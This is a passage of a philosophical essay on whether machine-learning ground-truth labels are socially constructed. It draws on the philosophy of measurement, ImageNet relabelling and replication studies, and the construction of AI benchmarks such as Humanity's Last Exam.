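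A better argument from contingency draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction*, which observes that if something other than the world determines our representations, we may lose confidence that they track anything independent of us. Suppose a radiologist marks every scan from a student clinic "healthy" because young patients rarely have cancer. Most of her labels will be true, but she would have written the same label on a scan with a tumour, so we can't learn anything about a particular patient from them. To discredit labels this way, a critic has to show that they would have stayed the same if the patients' health had been different, not just that another radiologist would have chosen different ones.

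Boghossian also asks how a description could make the fact it describes, since many facts are older than any description. He cites the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who denied that anyone could have died of tuberculosis before Robert Koch discovered the bacillus in 1882. By the same reasoning, a tumour on a 2010 scan did not exist in 2010 if no radiologist outlined it until 2026. And if communities make facts by describing them, a community that thinks the earth is flat and one that thinks it is round will make contradictory facts.

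Some facts depend on descriptions. Certain stars form the Big Dipper only because people picked them out as a figure. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought all facts were like this, but Boghossian replied that people can't pick out a constellation unless there are already stars.

A constructivist can try to avoid these problems by saying that every fact holds only relative to a theory or, for labels, a policy. On this view, nothing is simply a tumour, but some things are tumours according to the guidelines we accept. Boghossian then asks whether it is an absolute fact that we accept those guidelines. If it is, some facts are absolute, and it would be odd to be sure of facts about guidelines while doubting facts about tumours. If it isn't, the constructivist can only mean that according to guidelines we accept, there are guidelines we accept, according to which there are guidelines we accept,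 and so on for ever, which nobody could state or understand.

This dilemma works against the view that all facts are relative, but not against the middle claim. Someone who thinks a transcript is correct only relative to a convention can still accept that what the convention requires is an absolute fact.

### What "socially constructed" adds

In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) advises readers to ask what the point of calling something socially constructed is before they ask what the phrase means. People who make this claim usually want to show that the thing was not inevitable, and many add that it is bad and that we should change or abolish it. The claim is worth making only if others take the thing for granted. Hacking thinks a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve would probably be silly, because everyone knows that people set it up. By this test, the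 claim that ground truth is constructed is worth making, because developers often take their labels for granted.

Hacking also asks what people are supposed to have constructed. He distinguishes objects, such as rocks and people, from ideas, which for him include classifications. In his example, a book about the social construction of women refugees is mainly about the classification "woman refugee", which legislators, lawyers, social workers and the women themselves helped to shape. Hacking treats words such as "fact", "truth" and "reality" separately, calling them "elevator words" because they raise the level of a discussion. He is wary of arguments that slip from one of these words to another.

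The term "ground truth" makes it easy to confuse a data set and its categories with the truth of its labels. Högberg and colleagues use it as a countable noun, so "a ground truth" is a data set, which people obviously made. Its categories are ideas that people could have defined differently. Neither fact determines whether the labels are true. But because the data set's name contains the word "truth", "people construct ground truths" can sound like "people construct the truth".

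In *What is social construction?* (2001), Boghossian explains that calling something socially constructed means that it could not have existed unless we built it, and that we did not have to build it. A data set's label for a tumour is constructed in this sense, but the tumour itself meets neither condition.

There can be plain facts even about things that people create. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes brute facts, such as that there is snow near the summit of Everest, from institutional facts, which require human institutions. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people have the institution of money. In a later exchange (Smith and Searle 2003), Smith gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one. Although Utah exists only because of human institutions,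 an annotator who labels a satellite picture of Nevada "Utah" has made a mistake.

Searle adds that "objective" has two meanings. Mountains are objective in what he calls the ontological sense, because they exist whether or not anyone perceives them, while pains are not, because they exist only if someone feels them. A judgement is objective in the epistemic sense if its truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions about the matter. Such a judgement can be about something that depends on people. An object is a screwdriver only because people made it or use it as one, but it is not a matter of opinion that it is a screwdriver. Judgements about ontologically objective things can also be matters of opinion, such as "Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney". A label can therefore describe something that depends entirely on people and still be objectively true.

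Högberg and colleagues mention a study in which researchers inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to test how well people and neural networks could detect them. Because the researchers made both the nodules and the record of where they were, the labels are about as constructed as labels can be, and also about as certain. They are true only of the images, though, since the patients did not have these nodules.

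### Once the policy is fixed

The same reasoning applies to transcripts. If a client asks for a verbatim transcript of the speaker who said "um I was go- going to the the store", then "um I was going to the store" is wrong because it leaves out "go-" and the second "the".

Whether a label is correct under a policy does not depend on whether anyone has adopted that policy. If every transcription company switched to clean transcripts, a verbatim transcript of this recording would still have nine words. Adopting a policy only determines which truths a team records.

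If this reply is right, a label's correctness depends on both a policy and accurate recording, which is consistent with the middle claim but not the strong one. Even where a vote among annotators defines "offensive", a clerk who miscounts the votes will record the wrong label.

### When the policy needs interpreting

A constructivist may answer that nobody can simply settle what a policy means by writing it down, because people still have to decide what its words mean. This objection goes further than Kant's regress, which showed that annotators need judgement to apply a rule. If the objection holds, there may be nothing for that judgement to get right.

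In *The strengths of social constructivism*, Esmkhani (2024) defends against Boghossian the view that a community's practice determines which uses of a word are correct, rather than a meaning that exists before people use the word and dictates every later use. The main argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein: someone following a rule alone could not distinguish what is correct from what merely seems correct, because they would have no independent standard. Esmkhani thinks Boghossian begs the question by assuming that meaning is not social. He also objects that Boghossian mostly attacks relativism, when constructivists can hold that knowledge depends on society without holding that it varies between societies.

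Suppose the guidelines for verbatim transcripts say "write down every filler", and a speaker hums quietly before answering. A transcriber looks up the definition of a filler and finds "sounds such as *um* and *uh*", which leaves open whether a hum counts. Her supervisor says it does, and the team starts writing "mm". Plausibly, there was no correct answer until the team settled on one.

The objection is much less plausible for a clear "um". Even if social practice alone determines which sounds count as an "um", it does not determine which sound the speaker made. A community could spell the sound differently or leave it out of transcripts, but the speaker would still have made it. Boghossian's distinction between giving a word its meaning and making a sentence that contains the word true applies here too.

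The constructivist also needs the regress to stop somewhere. If people always had to interpret a word before using it, they would also have to interpret "our community counts this as a filler", and nobody could say what the community's practice was. Wittgenstein answered that interpretation ends in trained habit. Transcribers who have learned the convention simply write "um" when they hear one. The regress therefore leaves open only the cases that neither the written rules nor the shared practice settles. There are probably few of these for "um" and more for the legal rule about stumbles that bear on meaning or intent. A team can estimate how many there are by counting the items that careful annotators, after discussion, still think could go either way.

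### Labels that are wrong under any sensible policy

Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree labelled "strawberry". Anyone can tell that the label is wrong without knowing what kind of tree it is. It would be wrong whether the labelling policy required the species, the family or just "tree or no tree".

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller searched for label errors in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and sound benchmarks. They used a method called confident learning, which compares each label with the prediction of a model that has not trained on that item, and flags the item if the model is confident enough of a different label. Because the model could be wrong, they showed flagged items to five crowd workers each. The workers could choose the original label, the model's label, both or neither, and they counted an item as an error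 unless most workers chose the original.

On average, the workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. Northcutt and his co-authors estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet and 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that practitioners regularly find label errors in public data sets but generally don't document or publish them.

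A constructivist could object that Northcutt and his co-authors only replaced one set of human judgements with another. This is a fair description of some cases. If most workers chose "both" for a picture of a dog on a sofa, the original label was an error only under a policy that rejects a label whenever another also fits.

The objection doesn't work for the picture of the tree. The person who wrote "strawberry" would probably withdraw the label after a second look, and people following quite different policies would probably reject it too, because the picture shows a tree. If a label were correct merely because the original team had recorded it, that person would have no reason to withdraw it.

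This kind of agreement can still be wrong, because people who rely on the same source can share its mistakes, as the mushroom eaters did. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from methods that could easily have disagreed. The history of the thermometer shows how scientists can find such methods even without correct answers to start from.

### How temperature became measurable

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each maker calibrated thermometers to his own standard. As Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. But to check that water always boils at the same temperature, they needed a thermometer they could already trust.

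Boiling was surprisingly variable. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) lists some decisions investigators had to make, such as which visible signs counted as boiling, where to put the thermometer, and what shape of vessel to use. Water with little dissolved gas can get hotter than usual before it bubbles.

Even with two good fixed points, makers still had to decide how to mark the temperatures between them. Suppose a maker marks 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, and divides the space between them evenly. Thermometers that contain different liquids will then disagree, as these figures from *Inventing Temperature* show:

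| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each thermometer would be right if its liquid expanded evenly as the temperature rose. To find out which liquid does, an investigator would have to compare each liquid's volume with the temperature, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

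Some views about measuring temperature resemble the claims about ground truth. Operationalists hold that each type of thermometer defines its own standard of temperature. Conventionalists choose one instrument as the standard, perhaps because it makes the laws of heat simplest. Realists think that temperature exists independently of all the instruments, so when thermometers disagree, at most one can be right.

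The coordination problem is the more general difficulty of linking a quantity in a theory to a procedure in a laboratory. Reichenbach's coordinating principles were one response. According to *Coordination and Measurement*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that every measurement locates its target in a theoretical space that people have already constructed. He rejects the idea that we could examine nature, theory and measurement separately and compare them. Chang likewise thinks progress in measurement can't mean getting closer to the truth, if truth means correspondence to reality.

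Eran Tal, another philosopher of measurement, studied how scientists keep time. They define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium atom at absolute zero. No laboratory can reach absolute zero, so they use models to correct their clocks' readings. They then calculate the world's standard time by averaging many atomic clocks, giving more weight to those that have agreed well with earlier averages. Tal concludes that nobody can separate what people contribute to the resulting stability from what nature contributes.

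Isaac accepts most of this account but defends a modest realism. He argues that successful measurements converge, meaning that methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same value. In the early twentieth century, scientists estimated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, in several ways. Jean Perrin used Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan, who treated Brownian motion only as a source of noise, measured the charge of one electron with oil drops and divided the charge of a mole of electrons by it. If their assumptions had produced the value, it would be hard to explain why the two results nearly agreed.

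Isaac also emphasises precision. Early estimates of Avogadro's number had two or three significant figures, and by 2014 scientists had measured it to nine or more. They could not have achieved this by redefining their terms, because the distance between two numbers is settled before any measurement. Repeated results get closer together only if the thing measured is stable enough. In 2019 scientists fixed Avogadro's number by definition, which was safe only because the measurements agreed so well.

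Theory can also explain why some methods disagree. Water contracts as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C, so it is a poor liquid for a thermometer. Different gases at low pressure expand almost identically because their molecules hardly affect one another. Explanations like these allowed physicists to treat the water thermometer's readings as wrong, rather than as correct readings of a different quantity. A thermometer can be accurate even though people constructed the temperature scale.

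The level of detail in a definition also limits accuracy. Metrologists, who study measurement, call the resulting uncertainty "definitional uncertainty". "The temperature of this room" has no exact value to a thousandth of a degree, because the air is cooler by the window than by the radiator and the phrase doesn't specify where to measure. A more detailed definition would reduce this uncertainty, but a better thermometer wouldn't.

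Similarly, a labelling policy may not determine every label. Suppose a policy settles the correct labels for 980 of 1,000 photographs and leaves 20 open. If a system labels 940 of the 980 correctly, its accuracy on the full set is between 94% and 96%. The team could get a single figure by asking more annotators to vote on the other 20, but that figure would depend partly on how those annotators chose to fill the gaps in the policy. If a rival system is ahead only because of those 20 photographs, the policy gives no reason to call it more accurate.

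### Which labels have similar support

The method for combining atomic clocks resembles Dawid and Skene's method for combining annotators, since both give more weight to sources that agree with the rest. But annotators, unlike clocks, can agree more because a manager has added a rule to their guidelines.

Isaac does not count sorting things into categories as measurement. If a classification causes problems, people can always redraw its boundaries. When biologists found that guinea pigs differed from typical rodents, they could extend the category "rodent" or exclude guinea pigs from it, and their earlier concept didn't require either choice. They faced a similar choice about whether birds are dinosaurs. Most labels in machine learning are categories, so they lack the support that a numerical scale provides.

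Realists can appeal to natural kinds instead. A natural kind is a group whose members share many properties for an underlying reason. Lewis thought a good definition should pick out a feature that is a clue to other features, and natural kinds would explain why some definitions succeed. If a category matches a natural kind, independent tests should pick out nearly the same members because they detect different effects of the same cause. Labels vary widely in how far they have this kind of support:

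| Label | Checks other than more annotators | Why the checks might agree | What the policy still has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | Ask the writer | Writers and readers learned the same numerals | Whether to record what the writer meant or what readers see |
| Species | Compare anatomy and DNA | Common descent | How to treat hybrids and disputed boundaries |
| Tumour on a scan | Take a biopsy, follow the patient | The same abnormal growth affects both | How to classify borderline growths |
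| Emotion in a comment | Ask the writer | Disputed | Which emotions to list, and whether the writer's or the reader's counts |
| Offensiveness | Survey the people concerned | Shared norms, if there are any | Whose reaction counts, and whether it has to be justified |

Labels for digits are very reliable, although digits are not a natural kind. A mark is a 7 only because people invented numerals, so its being a 7 is what Searle calls an institutional fact, but it is seldom a matter of opinion. Labels based on a shared convention can therefore be as reliable as labels based on a natural kind. The hard cases come from sloppy handwriting, where the writer meant a 7 but every reader sees a 1.

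For species, the checks are more independent. A botanist who compares leaves and a geneticist who compares DNA use different evidence, and descent from common ancestors explains why they usually reach the same classification. Descent does not always determine where to draw the boundary between species, because populations can separate gradually.

Biopsies come closest to the agreement between independent methods that Perrin and Millikan provided for Avogadro's number. A radiologist interprets an image, a pathologist examines cells, and the later course of the disease provides a third check. If all three indicate cancer, the best explanation is that the patient has it. But the needle can miss the tumour, and pathologists may disagree about borderline growths. Doctors also rarely biopsy patients whose scans look normal, so a test set of only biopsied cases will leave out many of the cancers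 that radiologists miss.

Researchers disagree about whether emotions are natural kinds. Hacking describes the dispute between universalists such as the psychologist Paul Ekman, who think that evolution gave all humans certain basic emotions, and others who think that emotions differ between cultures. Hacking agrees with the philosopher Paul Griffiths that emotions could have an evolutionary basis and still be shaped by culture.

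An emotion label can be true even if this dispute is never resolved. As Searle points out, a pain exists only because someone feels it, but it is an objective fact that the person is in pain. Likewise, there may be a fact about whether the writer of a Reddit comment felt relieved, even if five annotators give five different answers. The annotators are guessing from a few words, and the writer would usually know better. If the policy instead defines the label as the emotion the comment conveys to readers, the annotators' reactions are direct evidence.

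Offensiveness has the least support of the five. "Most members of this group would find the remark offensive" is a factual claim that a survey can test, and three annotators from outside the group could easily get it wrong. But the answer may change, partly because of the labels, whereas a tumour doesn't change when a radiologist outlines it. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) describes how classifying people can change them, which then changes the classifications. Labelling remarks can similarly change which ones offend. If a website deletes every comment that contains a certain insult, some users will invent a substitute, and readers will learn to take offence at that instead.

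"This remark is offensive" can also mean that people would be right to take offence. A survey can't settle that, because the majority may be too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Whether such moral judgements can be objectively true is a separate philosophical question that the convergence of thermometers doesn't settle.

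## What a benchmark score supports

Even when every label in a test set is true, people can draw false conclusions from the score. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that select US patients for programmes offering extra care. The models predict what each patient's care will cost and treat a high cost as a sign of great need. Medical bills are a very reliable source of cost labels. But Black patients' care had cost much less than that of white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to it, and only 18% of the patients whom one such model selected were Black. The model's test score could support conclusions about how well it predicts cost, but not about how well it identifies need.

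Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. The same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, so validity belongs to the interpretation rather than the test. The idea comes from psychology. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking a test of something unobservable, such as intelligence, by building a theory that links the property to things people can observe and then testing the links. Samuel Messick later argued that validation should also cover the consequences of using a test. Michael Kane treated validation as an argument in which researchers state the conclusion, list the assumptions that lead to it from the score, and look for evidence for and against each assumption.

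Jacobs and Wallach brought this work into machine learning because computer scientists often confuse a construct with its operationalisation. They treat validity as a matter of degree and list several kinds of evidence for it, such as agreement with other measures of the same construct. They also ask that measures be reliable. One model of "teacher effectiveness" scored a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

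*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to chatbots and similar systems. To measure how much demeaning text a system produces, a team has to define "demeaning" before it decides how to count. The definition determines whether comparing people to animals counts as demeaning. The team can then ask whether its procedure works, for example whether crowd workers can spot such comparisons. A team that goes straight to hiring annotators may never discuss the definition.

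### What the formulas measure

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments and apply Kane's approach to them. The basic measurement is the empirical error, the average penalty on the test set. For a model *f* and *n* test items with inputs *xᵢ* and labels *yᵢ*,

empirical error(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

where ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch between output and label. If ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, the empirical error is 1 minus the accuracy. Researchers use it to estimate the expected error, the average penalty over everything the same source could supply:

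expected error(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

Here *X* is a random input, *Y* is its label, and E stands for the average over all such pairs.

Both formulas compare a model's outputs with labels, not with the mushroom or tumour that a label describes. Suppose a team gets one label in twenty wrong and will keep making the same mistakes. A model that always gives the true answer then has an expected error of 5%, while a model that has learned the team's mistakes could have an expected error of zero. A larger test set brings the empirical error closer to the expected error, but it doesn't correct for the team's mistakes.

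The formulas also limit how much a change of annotation policy can change a model's score. Two policies penalize a model differently only on inputs that they label differently. If they differ on 3% of inputs, a model that is 90% accurate under one policy must be between 87% and 93% accurate under the other.

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five inferences that people draw from scores, each with its own assumptions:

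| Inference | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will do about as well on new data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, a random sample, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related tasks and data, and one metric is informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It does about as well at the task itself | The benchmark describes the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success |
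| Predictability | No model could do better | The models are varied, the data plentiful, and the relevant features measured |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups, and has no harmful side effects |

Generalisation usually has the best support, because statistics can justify it when its assumptions hold, and a careful team can make sure they do. But it only covers a model's performance on more labels made in the same way. A different annotation policy changes *Y* even if the photographs stay the same, so a claim about performance across policies requires extrapolation.

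### Rebuilding ImageNet

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, whose makers collected photographs by web search and had crowd workers confirm the labels. They ask whether falling error rates on ImageNet show that models are getting better at classifying images in general.

Researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the same ImageNet test images, so it was unclear whether the models' accuracy would generalise to new ones. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals, gave at least ten crowd workers the original task for each, and selected 10,000. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place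 to third, while AlexNet, which dates from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

The newest models' scores dropped slightly less than those of older models. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence that years of adjustment to the old test don't explain the drop, because if they did, the newest models should have lost the most.

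Recht and colleagues suspected the choice of photographs, and they tested this by building three test sets from the same pool. They removed wrongly labelled images from all three by hand. The sets differed in the share of workers who had confirmed each label:

| Average share of workers confirming the label | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
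| 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs changed scores by about 14 points, roughly the whole range of accuracies among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. An ImageNet score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how the benchmark's makers chose the photographs.

Researchers still disagree about why scores fell on the set with 73% agreement, which was meant to match the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. If the new pool contained more doubtful photographs than the old one, matching on these estimates would have let in some that were less recognisable than estimated. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to images with several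 valid labels, which are more common in the new set.

Neither explanation seems to account for the whole drop. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) counted any valid label as correct, and the models still lost 5 to 8 points on the new photographs. Five people who had trained for the task scored within one point of their results on the original photographs. All five also co-wrote the study, but this is still good evidence that the new photographs were harder for the models but not for trained people.

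### Relabelling ImageNet

Other teams kept the photographs and changed the labels. Shankar and colleagues had three people review 182,597 predictions from 72 models, and found that 18.2% of the original test images had more than one correct label, a figure Freiesleben and Zezulka round to 20%. One photograph shows a groom and a woman's gown in the foreground, but its official label is "picket fence". In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found objects from more than one class in over a fifth of a 10,000-image sample. In nearly a third of those images, most annotators thought the official label did not describe the main object.

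Even the number of images with several correct labels depends on the annotation policy. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, put the share of such images at 33.3%. They attribute the higher figure to their original policy of labelling every visible object. Under that policy, annotators zoomed in on socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, so the team changed the rule to label objects that stand out at first sight.

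In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels to examine whether newer models had really improved. Five crowd workers judged each candidate label, and the team combined their answers with Dawid and Skene's method. Experts labelled only 256 images, as a check, although Freiesleben and Zezulka call the new labels "expert-provided". Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

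Beyer and colleagues conclude that the best models had partly learned the labelling habits of ImageNet's makers. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own classes. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student, a leading model, matched it 71% of the time. It seems to have learned which valid label the makers would choose.

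Most rankings survived the relabelling, but some close ones did not. The table gives the first model's lead over the second in percentage points.

| Relabelling | Models | Lead on original labels | Lead on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Noisy Student and BiT-L | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Beyer and colleagues | SimCLR and ResNet-50 | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| Volkov and colleagues | EffNetV2 and SigLIP2-g | 0.33 | −0.76 |

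Much of the difference in ranking in the last row seems to come from correcting mistakes rather than from choosing between two legitimate policies. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including a suspension bridge labelled "pier". On the new labels, SigLIP2-g gets about 366 more images right than EffNetV2, and about 250 of these come from the 4,150 images that have a valid class but whose original label the team rejected. The annotators may also have unintentionally favoured SigLIP2-g, because they could see suggestions from OpenCLIP, which also learned from images paired with text. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that such suggestions may have influenced the annotators.

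### From ImageNet to other tasks

There is better evidence that model rankings carry over to other datasets than that scores do. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks. In another study, Salaudeen and Hardt tested six learning algorithms that had each raised ImageNet scores and found similar gains when they trained them on a different collection called ImageNot. Scores, however, can fall sharply after small changes to the images.

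Conceptualisation needs an argument about what image classification is. ImageNet's competition allowed five guesses per image. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could therefore get full marks for a miniature schnauzer by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". If a photograph showed the same dog on a street, "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier" would count as a failure. Giving each image several labels and the model one guess would come closer to what most people mean by recognising the contents of a picture.

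In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used a survey of more than 4,200 US families to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best of 160 submissions scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. These low scores may reflect the limits of the data rather than how predictable lives are. The survey recorded 12,942 features, far more than the number of families, yet it missed things that mattered. In later interviews, researchers found that one child with unexpectedly good grades had a strong network of support outside her immediate family.

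Labelling can also limit how predictable the labels are. If annotators settled 10% of yes-or-no labels by tossing a coin, no model could match more than 95% of the labels on average, however easy the question. An observer might then attribute this limit to the task rather than the labelling.

Decisions depend on the consequences of different mistakes as well as on a valid interpretation of the score. Energy companies, for example, use weather forecasts to plan when to run backup power stations. The forecast with the lowest average error could still be the wrong choice if it misses the few windless evenings when backup matters most.

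### When new labels reverse a ranking

Relabelling can reverse a ranking even if the old and new labels agree on nearly everything. For example, on a test of 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, two legitimate labelling policies might agree on 950 questions and give opposite answers on the other 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 950 undisputed questions | 930 | 935 |
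| Correct on the 50 disputed questions, first policy | 20 | 5 |
| Total, first policy | 950 | 940 |
| Correct on the 50 disputed questions, second policy | 30 | 45 |
| Total, second policy | 960 | 980 |

Model A wins by 10 under the first policy, and model B wins by 20 under the second. Neither model has changed an answer.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let *U* be A's lead on the undisputed questions and *D* its lead on the disputed ones under the first policy. A's total lead is then *U* + *D*. Reversing a two-option answer turns every correct response into a mistake and every mistake into a correct response, so A's lead on the disputed questions becomes −*D* and its total lead becomes *U* − *D*. The order flips when these totals have opposite signs:

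(*U* + *D*)(*U* − *D*) < 0, which means *U*² < *D*², or |*D*| > |*U*|

The models swap places if and only if the gap between them is larger on the disputed questions than on the rest, whichever model leads on each. In the example, the difference is 15 on the disputed questions (*D*) and −5 on the rest (*U*).

If two models give the same answer to a disputed question, changing its label can't change the gap between their scores. A team can therefore check a ranking before it pays for new labels, by counting the disputed questions on which the models' answers differ. If one model's lead on the undisputed questions is larger than this count, it will stay ahead however the disputed questions are relabelled. This also works with more than two options, as long as each question counts equally. Here the models' answers differ on at least 15 disputed questions, so B's lead of 5 on the rest is too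 small to guarantee that B stays ahead.

### Testing whether a comparison is robust

A comparison is robust if it comes out the same under every legitimate annotation policy. Model A is robustly more accurate than model B if

accuracy(A, *p*) > accuracy(B, *p*) for every legitimate policy *p*

To test whether one model's lead over another holds across labelling policies, a team keeps both models' outputs fixed, labels the same inputs under each policy, and checks whether the same model always scores higher. The lead should also be too large to be explained by chance in which inputs were in the test.

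Volkov and colleagues' data allow a partial test of whether a labelling rule affects a comparison between models. Their annotators kept asking whether a toy gun counts as a gun, so the team labelled toys, drawings and other likenesses by what they depict and marked them as "renditions". This lets anyone who thinks likenesses shouldn't count leave them out. Among images with a single label, SigLIP2-g gets about 286 more right than EffNetV2. Only about 28 of these come from the 410 images marked simply as renditions, so SigLIP2-g would still lead by about 258 without them. On these images the comparison is robust to the rule about likenesses, though perhaps not to other rules.

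The test's weakness is that someone has to decide which policies are legitimate. If every policy is accepted, no comparison between models with different outputs is robust, because someone could write a policy that counts all of model B's outputs as correct. Choi and colleagues' conditions for transcription conventions exclude policies devised to favour a system, but they are less help against a company that tests its product under three legitimate policies and omits a fourth under which the product loses.

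Wallach and colleagues suggest settling definitions openly before designing the procedure, so that users, policymakers and members of marginalised groups can take part. Jacobs and Wallach similarly want disputes about values to be treated as disputes about values, not hidden in mathematics where the people affected can't easily join in. These are good proposals for who should be heard, but they don't cover what to do when the participants still disagree. A team can then at least publish the result under each policy, as Choi and colleagues do for word error rates. Readers who think one policy is illegitimate can ignore it and check whether the ranking holds under the others.

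Robustness also doesn't make the labels true, because every policy may rely on the same mistaken field guide.

### Whether rankings are enough

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank much better than claims about their error rates. Following Salaudeen and Hardt, they think rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress. The argument is strong for large differences over many years. AlexNet trails the best later models by more than 25 points on the original labels, on Beyer and colleagues' labels and on the recreated test set, so the field's progress is clear even without exact error rates.

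Benchmark rankings are weaker evidence of small improvements than of large ones, and most new papers report small ones. Accuracies can correlate highly across models that range from 21% to 83% even if the top models often swap places. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart models are. Noisy Student stayed ahead of BiT-L after Beyer and colleagues relabelled the images, but almost its entire lead disappeared. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the winner for predicting school grades changed more than half the time when researchers repeatedly resampled the test data.

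Rankings may also be stable partly because the models resemble one another. Shankar and colleagues found few changes in ranking when they allowed several labels per image, but warned that this might not last. Volkov and colleagues later compared models trained on ImageNet's labels with multimodal language models, which learn from text and images of many kinds. The new labels raised the accuracy of the first group by at most 1.2 points and that of the multimodal models by 5 to 6. The multimodal models still came last, but the new labels would have closed a smaller gap. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports the same pattern on part of the data, with models gaining less from better labels the more they depend on ImageNet's training data.

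The ranking of people and models is even less stable. On the original photographs, the best model that Shankar and colleagues tested against people scored 95.5%, higher than two of the five human labellers. On the recreated test it scored 89.6%, below all five. Researchers had been claiming superhuman accuracy on ImageNet since 2015, but such claims depend on a ranking that changed when the photographs were replaced.

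Many practical decisions need an absolute score. Suppose an automatic sorter would save a recycling plant money only if it identified at least 80% of items correctly. PNASNet scored 82.9% on the original ImageNet test and 72.2% on the recreated one, so it would be good enough if the plant's items resemble those in the original test. If they are more like those in the recreated test, PNASNet and every other model in that comparison would lose the plant money. Knowing that PNASNet is among the best three would not help the manager decide whether to buy it.

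## Answer keys, tests and graders in current AI benchmarks

Someone has to interpret a photograph or a recording before it can have a label. Many current benchmarks for language models seem to avoid the need for interpretation because a computer can check the answers, whether these are solutions to physics problems, repairs to faulty programs or mathematical proofs. If any test can do without an interpretive framework, it should be one of these. Auditors have recently found a great many faults in such tests. Many are ordinary mistakes, which realists and constructivists can both accept, but others come from choices the makers made before any model was tested.

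### Mistakes in answer keys

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present a test, usually called HLE, of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. They describe each answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

The way the organisers chose questions made wrong answer keys more likely. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts competing for $500,000 in prizes submitted more than 70,000 questions. Only the roughly 13,000 that several leading models failed to answer correctly went on to human review. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of the submissions, or about 1,400, had wrong keys and all of them passed, they would make up about 11% of the 13,000. Human reviewers could still catch them, but only by checking answers to questions selected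 for being hard.

In April 2025 the organisers removed errors that the public had reported for a reward, along with questions that were easy to look up. They found the searchable questions by picking out those that models answered correctly only with web search, then checking these by hand. Removing the errors made the answer key more accurate. The searchable questions had nothing wrong with their answers, so removing them changed what the test measures.

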